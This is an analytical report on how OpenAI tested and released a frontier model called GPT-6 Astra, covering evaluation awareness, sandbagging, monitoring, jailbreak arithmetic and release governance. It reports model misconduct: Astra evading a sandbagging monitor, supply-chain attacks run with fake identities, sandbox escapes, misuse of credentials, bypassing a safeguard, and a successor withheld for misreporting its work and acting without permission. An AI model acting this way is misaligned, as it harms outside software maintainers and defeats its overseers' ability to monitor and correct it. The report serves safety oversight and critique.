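**Weak elicitation** is the most common failure. The usual sign is a score that jumps when testers change something other than the model. When OpenAI asked Astra to build working demonstrations of security flaws, it completed 2.4 per cent of the requests in its standard configuration and 92 per cent with the wider access that OpenAI gives to vetted defenders. The underlying model was the same, so a tester who knew only the first number would have greatly underestimated what it could do.

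The time allowed and the number of attempts also affect test results. Astra needed 29 hours for its first browser attack, so a test that stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. On Irregular's CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack scenarios, Astra's average success rate was 59 per cent, but it solved nine of the ten at least once. The average is the relevant figure for a company deciding whether to trust the model with a job, but the number of scenarios solved at least once matters more when an attacker can try again.

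**Saturated tests** have become too easy to distinguish one model from the next. For Astra, OpenAI retired both of the cybersecurity tests it had used to assess High capability, and it is considering retiring two of the four biology tests in the table above. Saturation is less harmful when staff only need to know whether a model has passed a low threshold, but it is a serious problem when they need to know how far past the threshold the model is, as they do when deciding between High and Critical.

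Tests can also leak information about their answers or measure the wrong thing. In one retired biology test, a model had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many correct answers there were. Some interim versions of Astra worked out that there was exactly one, because a setting in the test environment had "single_true" in its name. OpenAI found this by reading transcripts. The released Astra scored 0.0 per cent on the same test, compared with 7.6 per cent for its predecessor, and the flaw OpenAI describes does not explain the drop. In another retired test, an AI model graded the answers, so a stronger model might have gained points by copying the grader's mistakes.

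**Evaluation awareness** means that a model recognises it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues list it among the reasons reliable pre-release testing has become harder. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples at one high effort setting, compared with 27.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5. The figure was 50.6 per cent at Astra's maximum setting.

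The rate depends heavily on how realistic the test is. When OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' past coding tasks with simulated tools, Astra showed awareness in 9.6 per cent of cases. The rate in the original traffic, which came from several models, was 0.76 per cent. OpenAI also had another model guess which of two transcripts was real, and it picked the Astra simulation 42.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

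All of these figures come from the model's written reasoning, so they too are lower bounds. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that Astra, without writing out any reasoning, can solve competition mathematics problems that take humans 30.9 minutes, up from 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI cautioned that leaked problems might have inflated the estimate. A model that can reason this much without writing anything down can presumably also notice that it is being tested without writing that down.

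A model's awareness that it is being tested undermines tests of what it will choose to do more than tests of what it can do. A person who knows they are sitting an exam usually tries harder. The serious problem for capability tests is sandbagging, where a model recognises the test and does badly on purpose, which is on OpenAI's research list.

OpenAI tested whether it would notice **deliberate underperformance**, or sandbagging, by telling Astra to do badly. Astra's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When Astra was also told to hide what it was doing, a monitoring model that read its reasoning and looked specifically for sandbagging caught fewer than 11 per cent of cases. The same monitor caught nearly all cases of sandbagging by GPT-5.6 Sol. On an internal programming test, it caught none of Astra's. OpenAI concludes that if Astra sandbagged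 covertly, the company would "likely be unable to catch it reliably".

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary released with the system card, lists this among the most important points about the launch and adds that the findings come largely from tests in which staff told the model to evade monitoring. Nobody has shown that Astra underperforms without being told to. Still, the framework's suggested remedies are to find an elicitation method that overcomes sandbagging or to use a cautious upper estimate, and both are hard to apply to behaviour that staff cannot detect. Astra lost about a fifth of its score when told to do badly. As a loose illustration, a hidden loss of the same proportion would turn a pass into a fail on the closest of the four Critical biology tests.

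If Astra was sandbagging, OpenAI may have been wrong to place it below Critical in biology and below High in self-improvement, because both findings rest on scores that were not high enough. On one self-improvement test, Astra fixed 78 per cent of 41 real bugs from the company's research, which OpenAI judged to be short of the High level. Even without sandbagging, that score has an interval of 63 to 88 per cent. Sandbagging does not cast doubt on the Critical finding for cybersecurity, because a model cannot fake a working attack by trying less hard.

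**Too little time** makes each of the other problems worse. Apollo tested for three days, two of them with high-volume access to a version whose reasoning it could read. It found little misbehaviour, but given the high rates of awareness and the short window, it did not regard this as substantial evidence either way. AISI could not complete its planned tests of whether monitors can follow Astra through long tasks, and said limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

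### What outside evaluators add

Outside evaluators use tests that the developer did not design and may never have seen. OpenAI's four biology tests for the High level are all question-and-answer tests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, also had Astra carry out longer tasks on its own. When asked to rebuild published biological AI models, a version of Astra without refusal training reached 83 per cent of the published performance, against 69 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Two of SecureBio's question sets did not show this improvement. Astra did no better than its predecessor on one and worse on the other.

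Outsiders can also find behaviour that the developer's own test did not bring out. OpenAI built a trap to see whether Astra would attack surrounding infrastructure when it could not solve a hacking exercise, and Astra never did. AISI built a different simulation of a difficult exercise, in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, so AISI is unsure what it would do in a real one, but OpenAI's result clearly does not generalise very far.

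The value of such work depends on what the developer provides. To measure ability, evaluators need a version of the model that does not refuse requests and has its automatic filters switched off, as SecureBio had. They also need a model close to the one the company will release, enough computing capacity to run thousands of samples, and time to investigate odd results. If they are looking for awareness of being tested or deliberate underperformance, they need to read the model's full reasoning. In some tests, AISI received only summaries of this reasoning, and up to 80 per cent of these were missing on long simulated cyber tasks.

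This access creates risks because it puts a more dangerous version of the model in more places. Irregular ran its tests in isolated environments without public internet access, and OpenAI said in August that it would give its testing partners recommended security controls for high-risk work. Evaluators also need the same access to older models to measure change. Apollo could not read the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, so it compared Astra with GPT-5.5. As a result, its figures cannot be used to determine how much of the rise in awareness is new with Astra.

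## Judging whether the safeguards are enough

Once OpenAI concluded that Astra could break into well-protected software without help, it could release the model only if the safeguards were good enough. Staff use the Safeguards Report to try to show that the safeguards meet this standard.

### What goes into a Safeguards Report

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff first match each plausible route to severe harm with safeguards that exist or that the company should build. They then choose how to measure how well each safeguard works and what result would be good enough. The resulting report covers the residual risk and any important limitations of the evidence.

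Suppose a model is rated High in biology. One route to harm is that a person with some laboratory training asks for help growing a known pathogen and claims the work is vaccine research. Staff might rely on trained refusals to block that route, hire testers to try the same false claim, and require that no tester get a usable procedure within 100 hours. The 100-hour limit is invented for this example. The framework contains no such figures, but OpenAI does suggest scoring attacks by the resources testers needed to succeed.

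OpenAI treats malicious users and misaligned models as separate problems, and lists claims staff could try to establish about each. In the table, a jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, and red-teamers are people or programs that attack a system to test it.

| Claim | What it means | How staff might test it |
|---|---|---|
| **Malicious user** | | |
| Robustness | The user cannot get the model to help | Red-teaming, rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks, counts of jailbreaks in past releases |
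| Usage monitoring | The company stops the user before the harm grows too large | Share of harmful requests caught, false alarms, response times, time to patch a known jailbreak |
| Trusted access | The people who get access will not cause this harm | Release to wider groups in stages, with a watch for abuse |
| **Misaligned model** | | |
| Lack of autonomy | The model cannot carry out the harm alone | Tests of long, unaided tasks |
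| Value alignment | The model avoids harm even without instructions | Situations built to tempt it, reports from past use |
| Instruction alignment | The model follows instructions that rule the harm out | Large-scale realistic use; an escape from a container counts against the claim |
| Oversight | People or other AI systems detect and stop harmful actions | A deliberately hostile agent, to see how often monitors catch it |
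| System design | The model lacks the access it would need | Attacks on the containment, including on weaker copies of it that should give early warning |

OpenAI requires at least one of these claims to address each plausible known route. The report will not cover routes that nobody has thought of, and a known route may have only one protection. In practice, the company uses several. In November, OpenAI described layers that back one another up and said the Hugging Face break-in had shown why it should not rely on sandboxing (running a model in a closed environment) alone.

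Developers also can no longer make some safety claims as models improve. OpenAI could once have argued that its models were unable to carry out a cyberattack alone. It cannot argue this for Astra, which built a browser attack in 29 hours without advice, so it has to rely on alignment, oversight and system design.

The framework's worked examples are all for High models. For Critical models, OpenAI wrote little more than that safeguards must hold up against both malicious people and misaligned models, during development as well as after release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* goes a little further, saying that safeguards must robustly stop people from using the model to exploit unknown flaws or run complete attacks on hardened targets, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes on its own.

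### Refusals, and what a second layer adds

In OpenAI's headline robustness result, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell nearly fivefold, from 41 to 8.5 per cent.

Part of that drop may come from the choice of prompts. OpenAI explains in the system card that attacker models wrote the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests to defeat earlier models, so those models would be expected to score low. A real attacker would look for Astra's own weaknesses. But half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which is better evidence that the improvement carries over to unfamiliar attacks.

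The system card's jailbreak tests cover the model alone. The released product also has classifiers, separate programs that check for harmful exchanges. Suppose the classifier misses 5 per cent of attacks. If the two layers fail independently, the chance that an attempt gets past both is

0.085 × 0.05 = 0.00425, or about 0.43 per cent.

That sounds reassuring until the attacker tries again. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is

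1 − (1 − 0.00425)²⁰⁰ ≈ 57 per cent.

| Chance of at least one success | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, refusals only | 8.5% | 59% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Astra, with the classifier | 0.43% | 4.2% | 35% | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with the same classifier | 2.1% | 19% | 87% | 98% |

These numbers depend on five assumptions:

- A real attacker does as well per attempt as the prompts in OpenAI's test.
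- The classifier misses 5 per cent of attacks, a figure made up for this example.
- The model and the classifier fail independently of each other.
- Each attempt is independent of the one before.
- Nobody closes the attacker's account.

The third assumption is probably the least realistic. A request dressed up as routine maintenance on the user's own server may look harmless to the model and the classifier for the same reason. If the classifier misses 5 per cent of attacks overall but 40 per cent of those that have already fooled the model, each attempt has a 3.4 per cent chance of success, eight times as high as before. The attacker then has an even chance of at least one success after about 20 attempts, instead of 163.

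Repeated attempts are not independent. A trick that fails will often fail again when the attacker rewords it, so 200 versions of one idea are less likely to succeed than 200 different ideas. But a trick that works usually keeps working, so after the first success the attacker may get as many answers as they like until someone fixes the flaw. In one of OpenAI's multi-turn tests, the attacker adapts to the model's replies. If the attacker is allowed *n* attempts, Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Because this test accounts for persistence, it is a more useful measure of robustness than the share of single requests refused.

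Closing accounts helps a great deal, because an attacker who is caught needs a new account to try again. Suppose the classifier also checks requests that the model refuses, and the company closes an account at the first alert. The chance that an account produces a success before it closes is 0.00425 ÷ (0.00425 + 0.95), or 0.45 per cent, so an attacker would need about 190 accounts to get back to a 57 per cent chance of success. If the classifier checks only the answers that the model gives, the chance is 5 per cent per account, and 14 accounts are enough for a better than even chance. This is why OpenAI's framework suggests measuring how easily red-teamers can open new accounts without being noticed.

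Classifiers also flag legitimate work, as OpenAI warns Astra's users, so no company can close every account at its first alert. OpenAI takes a milder step with accounts it considers higher risk by having the model refuse a broader range of their requests.

OpenAI relies on trusted access to control Astra's most dangerous abilities. It first gave the model's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them through Daybreak Blue, its access programme for defensive security work. In the tests of working demonstrations, Astra refused vetted defenders far less often than it refused the public. For these defenders, OpenAI depends mainly on choosing the right people and on how well they protect their accounts. Someone who stole a defender's login could make many requests that Astra would refuse from the public, without needing a jailbreak.

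### Watching the model

The oversight claim depends on monitors that OpenAI expanded in August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every fragment of text it produces. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which review the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to pause the work. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that a central control can then stop further output in research within 35 seconds.

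The whole response can therefore take about an hour, which is quick compared with the attacks seen so far. When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their sandbox, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The actual break-in came more than 30 hours later. The replay was a fairly easy test, because OpenAI had expanded the monitoring in response to that incident. Better evidence comes from September, when the monitors flagged a training model's unauthorised internet access within 15 minutes.

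The time available for a response is shrinking. In an AISI exercise covered in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 to seize control of part of a simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model, took 15.4 hours and $168. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a router fault gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The times are therefore a poor guide to how the models would do against a real company, but the difference between them is large.

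A fast monitor is no help if it misses the harmful behaviour. Under the demanding test in OpenAI's framework, monitors should catch most harmful behaviour even from an agent trained to be as hostile as possible. The monitor that caught fewer than 11 per cent of cases when staff told Astra to underperform and hide it would clearly fail. OpenAI points out that staff had asked for the evasion, and suggests in its safety overview that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Both points are reasonable, but the first relies on the model not hiding its behaviour unless told to.

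Testers can also make a monitor look better than it is by choosing weak attacks. On 23 November, AISI published a case study of how the choice of attack strategy can undermine claims that monitors are reliable. A monitor could catch nearly every clumsy act of sabotage but very few careful ones, so its overall detection rate would depend on how many of each the testers tried.

For the public release, OpenAI added a similar monitor to all of Astra's work with tools. When the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the user may have to review the action before the model continues. In the API, which other companies use to build Astra into their own software, the task stops. The framework suggests testing whether users understand such warnings and act on them in time, but *Path to Astra* does not describe a test of that kind.

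### Two tests with opposite results

To support the alignment claims, OpenAI cites the decoy test in which Astra never attacked the surrounding infrastructure. OpenAI built the decoys into the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test its agents were running when they attacked Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the decoys in 56 per cent of tests. In another test, each exercise began just after an automatic reviewer had blocked one of the model's actions, and Astra never tried to get around the reviewer.

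On 28 September AISI published an evaluation, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. A supply-chain attack inserts malicious code into software that other people install. In AISI's simulation, Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

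| | OpenAI's decoy test | AISI's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden target | Security infrastructure around the test | Software outside the scope of a security test |
| What counts | Any attempt to reach the target | A completed supply-chain attack |
| Cyber safeguards | Recording but not blocking | Classifiers off |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% | 6.3% |
| Astra | 0% | 29.2% |

The models ranked in opposite order in the two tests, and the explanation must be in the situations the tests used. Neither test had safeguards that could block the model, so missing safeguards do not explain the difference. Chance does not explain it either, because if Astra attacked the decoys at the rate AISI found, even nine runs without an attack would happen less than 5 per cent of the time.

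AISI's simulation gave the model more opportunity for misconduct. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* describes how Astra received a summary of earlier failed attempts, proposed an attack outside the permitted scope and wrote malicious code for another organisation's software. It invented identities, submitted harmless contributions to build trust, and used other fake accounts to post supportive comments until the reviewer accepted the code. Completing an attack like this takes skill, so GPT-5.6 Sol may have had a lower completion rate because it was less capable. But AISI also found that Astra had a higher overall rate of unauthorised attack activity than the older models.

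Astra often asked for permission first, which GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The automated reply was to use its best judgement, which Astra sometimes took as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A real client might have said no, but many agents will run where nobody is there to answer, so the problem is realistic.

When AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to listed, local parts of the environment, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. Evaluation awareness limits both tests. AISI says only that it is "possible" Astra would attempt the same thing outside a simulation, and a model may leave OpenAI's decoy alone because it suspects a trap.

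OpenAI modelled its decoy test on a failure it already knew about, and has since corrected the system card to explain how the test relates to training. Astra may have learned to respect the infrastructure around a test without learning to respect other people's software. That is only a guess, but it would fit both results.

These findings mean that OpenAI cannot justify releasing Astra on alignment alone and also needs the blocking safeguards. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, wrote that the system card depicts a model researchers cannot "confidently control". The evidence supports that description of the model by itself, but both tests left out the safeguards, so they cannot show whether the released product is out of control.

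### What a clean result can prove

Ruling out misbehaviour takes as many clean runs as ruling out an ability. If a model misbehaves in none of *n* independent runs, its true misbehaviour rate could still be as high as *p* at 95 per cent confidence, where (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. When *n* is large, *p* is roughly 3/*n*.

| Runs without misbehaviour | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
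| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

*Path to Astra* reports the decoy results as percentages, but its text doesn't give the number of runs. Even a small number would show that Astra behaves better than GPT-5.6 Sol in this test, because four runs without misbehaviour are enough to rule out Sol's rate of 56 per cent. Showing that Astra misbehaves less than once in a thousand runs would take about 3,000 runs, and the result would hold only for situations like the decoy test. OpenAI added a similar warning to the system card on 9 September: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

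Replaying OpenAI employees' coding tasks gives a more useful figure, because the tasks are numerous and resemble ordinary work. Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. In one flagged case, Astra extracted a service credential and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it altered a deployment script to get around a safeguard. None of this comes close to severe harm, and the difference between the models is too large to be due to chance.

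The rate is about one flag per 1,600 tasks, so a million similar tasks would produce more than 600 flags. OpenAI is right that Astra behaves better than its predecessor at this kind of work, but people use these models so much that rare misbehaviour will still happen every day.

### How small a risk is small enough

OpenAI announced on 1 September that it believed Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. AI Lab Watch had already complained that this phrase doesn't specify a level of assurance. Two SAG members could agree on every figure in a Safeguards Report and still disagree about whether to recommend release, and the framework would not show which of them was right.

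The defence for not setting a limit on overall risk is that nobody can calculate it. Suppose 1,000 people make a determined effort to misuse a model, and each has the 57 per cent chance from the earlier example of getting one forbidden answer. About 570 of them would succeed. If one in a thousand of those can turn the answer into severe harm, the expected number of severe harms is 0.57. If only one in a million can, it is 0.00057. Nobody has the data to choose between those two rates, so a limit on the total would mostly depend on how optimistic the staff were that few people could turn an answer into severe harm.

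This is a good argument against a single number for everything, but a much weaker one against numbers for the parts that people can measure. OpenAI's own procedure already calls for a pass mark for each safeguard, and it could publish at least some of them before testing begins. For instance, it might require that fewer than one attacker in a hundred get unsafe help within 200 attempts, and state how confident it wants to be of that. OpenAI would have good reason to keep the exact settings of its classifiers secret, but publishing a target for the attacker's success rate would reveal very little. SAG would still have to judge the safeguards as a whole, but outsiders could at least see whether the company had met its own targets.

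Under the current standard, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, Astra's planned successor, in September. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes an interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model was less honest with users about what it had done and more inclined to go ahead without permission. But OpenAI's chief executive treated the decision as normal business, since the model would not have been good for users. A model that is dishonest about its work is a bad product as well as a risk, so this case does not show whether OpenAI would withhold a risky model that customers loved.

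### When a rival has weaker safeguards

OpenAI's policy lets it relax its safeguards after a rival releases a model with weaker ones, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, OpenAI announces the change publicly, and its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's. OpenAI must also share information to support that last claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would even consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had released a similar one. That is possible under the clause, but the clause concerns only the level of safeguards, and OpenAI would still need some.

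The reasoning makes sense for misuse. If an unprotected model already gives anyone the help they want, a second company's strict refusals inconvenience researchers without stopping many criminals. How far that holds depends on whether the models are equally capable and whether attackers try both. Suppose an attacker uses both models, with a 60 per cent chance of success on the rival's and a 5 per cent chance on OpenAI's. The chance of at least one success is 62 per cent. If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards until its own figure is 20 per cent, the combined chance rises to 68 per cent. OpenAI decides whether those six percentage points are a "meaningful" increase.

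The argument does not work for misaligned models. A person who wants help with an attack needs only one model, so a rival's unprotected model partly replaces OpenAI's. But a model that attacks outside systems on its own initiative adds to the danger from other models, so a rival's carelessness is no reason to watch Astra less closely. OpenAI's clause covers whole capability areas and does not distinguish misuse from misalignment.

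Another danger is that several companies could use the same reasoning. Each could weaken its safeguards until they were only slightly stronger than those of the least careful developer, and truthfully say that its own change had added little risk. The duty to stay more protective than that rival limits how far any one company can go, but all of them could still end up close to the rival's level.

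A rival's safeguards can influence a release even when OpenAI does not invoke the clause. In an ordinary review, SAG must consider the baseline risk from other companies' models, including what is publicly known about their safeguards. OpenAI has to announce a formal adjustment, but the framework does not require an announcement when a reviewer finds a risk easier to accept because someone else has already created it.

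OpenAI justified Astra's release by the strength of its own safeguards and did not rely on the clause. Its November proposal for shared standards would reduce the need for such a clause. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says it paused training at a competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. The criteria for passing the first capability limit would focus on whether people can monitor the models, but the proposal does not specify who would enforce them.

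### Safety cases and Anthropic's Risk Reports

A Safeguards Report resembles an older kind of document, the safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and note their history in safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for AI developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

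A safety case differs from a Safeguards Report mainly in its argument. Staff could fill a Safeguards Report with good test results and leave the reader to work out whether they show that the safeguards are enough. In a safety case, they have to start from a claim, such as "this training run will not damage any system outside the company", and break it into parts that each need their own evidence. They might argue that the model cannot reach the internet, that monitors would catch it if it did, and that staff could stop it before it caused damage. When the model in September's training run did reach the internet, a safety case would have made it obvious that preventing damage now depended on the monitors catching it and staff stopping it in time.

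OpenAI published guidelines on 29 September that call for safety cases before reinforcement learning runs on frontier models. The guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, should review each case, and that any of them should be able to veto the run. This is stricter than release review, in which SAG only advises. Research leaders would also be held accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews, and a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time.

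The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes OpenAI calling safety cases "an aspirational north star". OpenAI doubted that it could make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. By November it said it had introduced them. thezvi was unsure whether the September plan would be enough, but thought full implementation would be a vast improvement. The veto seems the most valuable part, because the people who write a safety case usually want the project to go ahead, and a well-organised argument can make weak evidence look stronger. Someone with the power to say no therefore has to look for weaknesses in the case.

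Anthropic periodically publishes Risk Reports, which it introduced in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. They cover its models together and describe what the models can do, how they might cause harm, what protections are in place and how high Anthropic judges the overall risk to be. OpenAI's Safeguards Reports, by contrast, each cover a particular deployment.

A periodic report can fall behind when developers release several models a year, so a new model needs its own assessment in the meantime. But a report covering all of a company's models catches combined risk that a review of one launch can miss. If a company has five models in use, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of contributing to a disaster, the chance that at least one of them does is 4.9 per cent. Reviewers who look at each launch separately might approve all five without anyone having decided that 4.9 per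 cent was acceptable.

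## Making the release decision and checking it from outside

After SAG makes its recommendation, OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or a delegate) makes the final decision and accepts the residual risk on the company's behalf.

### Who can overrule whom

SAG has little independence from leadership, which appoints its members for one-year terms and decides whether to reappoint them. Leadership also appoints the chair, who makes any final decision SAG needs and so could in principle send leadership a recommendation that most members oppose. Leadership can also go ahead without SAG. OpenAI writes in the framework that SAG "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

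A single decision-maker makes it clear who is accountable and lets the company act fast when a severe risk appears suddenly. This works well when the chief executive wants to be careful and needs good information, but it offers much less protection against one who already has the information and wants to release anyway.

In that case only the board can step in, by reversing the decision. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports, but the framework does not require leadership to tell the board before a release or to report that it has gone against SAG's advice. The board may therefore review a release only after it has happened. If OpenAI had already published the model's weights, reversing the decision would not undo the release.

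Outsiders see very little of this process. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for a major release, but not SAG's recommendation. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that it believed the model's safeguards were sufficient, but it did not mention SAG or name the person who approved the release. Readers cannot tell whether SAG backed the decision, attached conditions to it or opposed it.

Anthropic has spread the decision a little more widely. Under the 2025 version of its policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision together. Before going ahead, they informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects board members. Under Google DeepMind's framework, internal governance bodies judge whether the safety case is adequate before general release. Requiring a colleague's agreement makes it harder for one executive to push a decision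 through, but none of the three companies gives an outsider a vote.

### The dispute over the preparedness team

SAG also depends on the staff who run the tests and write the reports. OpenAI's 2023 framework set up a Preparedness team, according to the entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, an archive of AI policies. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face break-in.

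On 18 August, TNW updated *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), its article based on the Financial Times report, with a denial from an OpenAI spokesperson: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. TNW conceded that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

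As TNW points out, nobody disputes that senior staff within existing teams now handle the separate risks. The two accounts differ mostly on whether what remains should be called a team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run preparedness since February, moved to a narrower job on the implications of self-improving AI.

Both structures have advantages. A specialist who sits with the engineers hears about problems sooner, and warnings sent to a central risk team can pile up unread. But engineers who are about to ship a product are not the ideal people to assess it, and somebody has to notice when two moderate risks combine into a large one. Version 2 of the framework gives no role to a separate preparedness team, so OpenAI would not have broken the framework even if the Financial Times is right. The reorganised staff also produced an unwelcome finding about a week after the reported break-up, when OpenAI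 announced that Astra might be Critical.

### Astra, from first warning to release

OpenAI must halt work on a Critical model only until it has specified a Critical standard. The table therefore shows what the company had published about that standard by the time of each decision about Astra.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | What OpenAI published about the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI cannot rule out the Critical level, and pauses Astra work that fails its stricter controls | A list of controls, including isolated test environments, restricted network and tool access, encryption and monitoring |
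| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training and a longer hold on its largest planned run | Wider monitoring requirements for training and tests |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run | Nothing until 1 September, when it says new requirements were in place before the restart |
| 1 September | OpenAI finds that Astra is Critical and that its safeguards are sufficient for release | The general aims that safeguards must meet against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model |
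| 3 September | OpenAI begins the release | A system card that describes the controls on internal use, including alignment tests that a model must pass first |

OpenAI attributes the two-week pause, which resembles the halt that the rule requires, to the Hugging Face break-in. It stopped some training, including some of Astra's, to harden its infrastructure. The company responded to Astra's own abilities on 7 August, when it paused the internal activities that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements and let the others continue.

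Whether that was enough depends on when the duty to halt begins. The rule applies to models that have reached the threshold, and OpenAI announced on 1 September that its model had done so. By then it had written several sets of controls, so arguably it no longer had a reason to halt. But elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI says that models "forecasted to reach Critical capability" also need additional safeguards during development. If the duty to halt covers those models too, it began no later than 7 August. The controls OpenAI published that day were fairly specific about security and monitoring, but they said little about misuse beyond that OpenAI was testing its safeguards harder.

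OpenAI probably complied with the rule as written, at least on the first reading. But the rule requires little, because the company does not have to publish its standard or get anyone else to approve it. OpenAI published the general aims for a Critical model's safeguards in the same post that announced Astra had met them. Its guidelines on safety cases for training came out on 29 September, almost four weeks after the release began. So nobody outside the company could have used a published standard to predict the decision or to argue beforehand that Astra fell short.

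OpenAI had expected to write a revised framework first, which would have been the obvious place for that standard. In Version 2, OpenAI promises to review the framework at least once a year, but it can keep that promise without changing the text.

OpenAI presents its conduct in August as evidence of restraint. On release day its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company must be willing to slow down "when our confidence in safety is not sufficient", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI used the 27 days between the first public warning and the release to strengthen and test its defences. But delay also keeps defenders from using the abilities that could help attackers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits would block some legitimate security work.

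Critics can point to an incident during internal testing, when an experimental version of Astra gained administrator-level control over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure and staff did not notice at once, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws*. Outside testers were also short of time. If Apollo had only three days with the model and AISI could not finish its planned monitoring tests, it is hard to see why OpenAI could not have waited another fortnight. OpenAI may have had good reasons not to wait, but they are not in its announcement.

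OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that organisations in the Daybreak programme got the model first, with paying ChatGPT users and developers to follow "in the coming days". This gives a company a chance to spot obvious failures among a small group of customers, but a few days is too short to learn much about rare failures.

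Before version 2 of its framework, as Fortune noted, OpenAI had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". The contrast with Astra is smaller than it seems, because the older framework scored a model's risk with its safeguards in place, so good enough safeguards could have brought a very capable model down to medium.

### The model OpenAI shelved and the one it released

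OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but said on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain's explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority or for telling users about its work.

OpenAI's framework commits it to publishing results only for major deployments, so it did not have to publish a system card for a model it had shelved. Oddly, this means outsiders are entitled to the least information about reviews that end in a decision not to release. Jain did not say how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of the standard or exactly what the standard was.

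That makes its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, harder to judge. OpenAI released Astra on 17 November, seven weeks later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) adds that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off the models' internet access.

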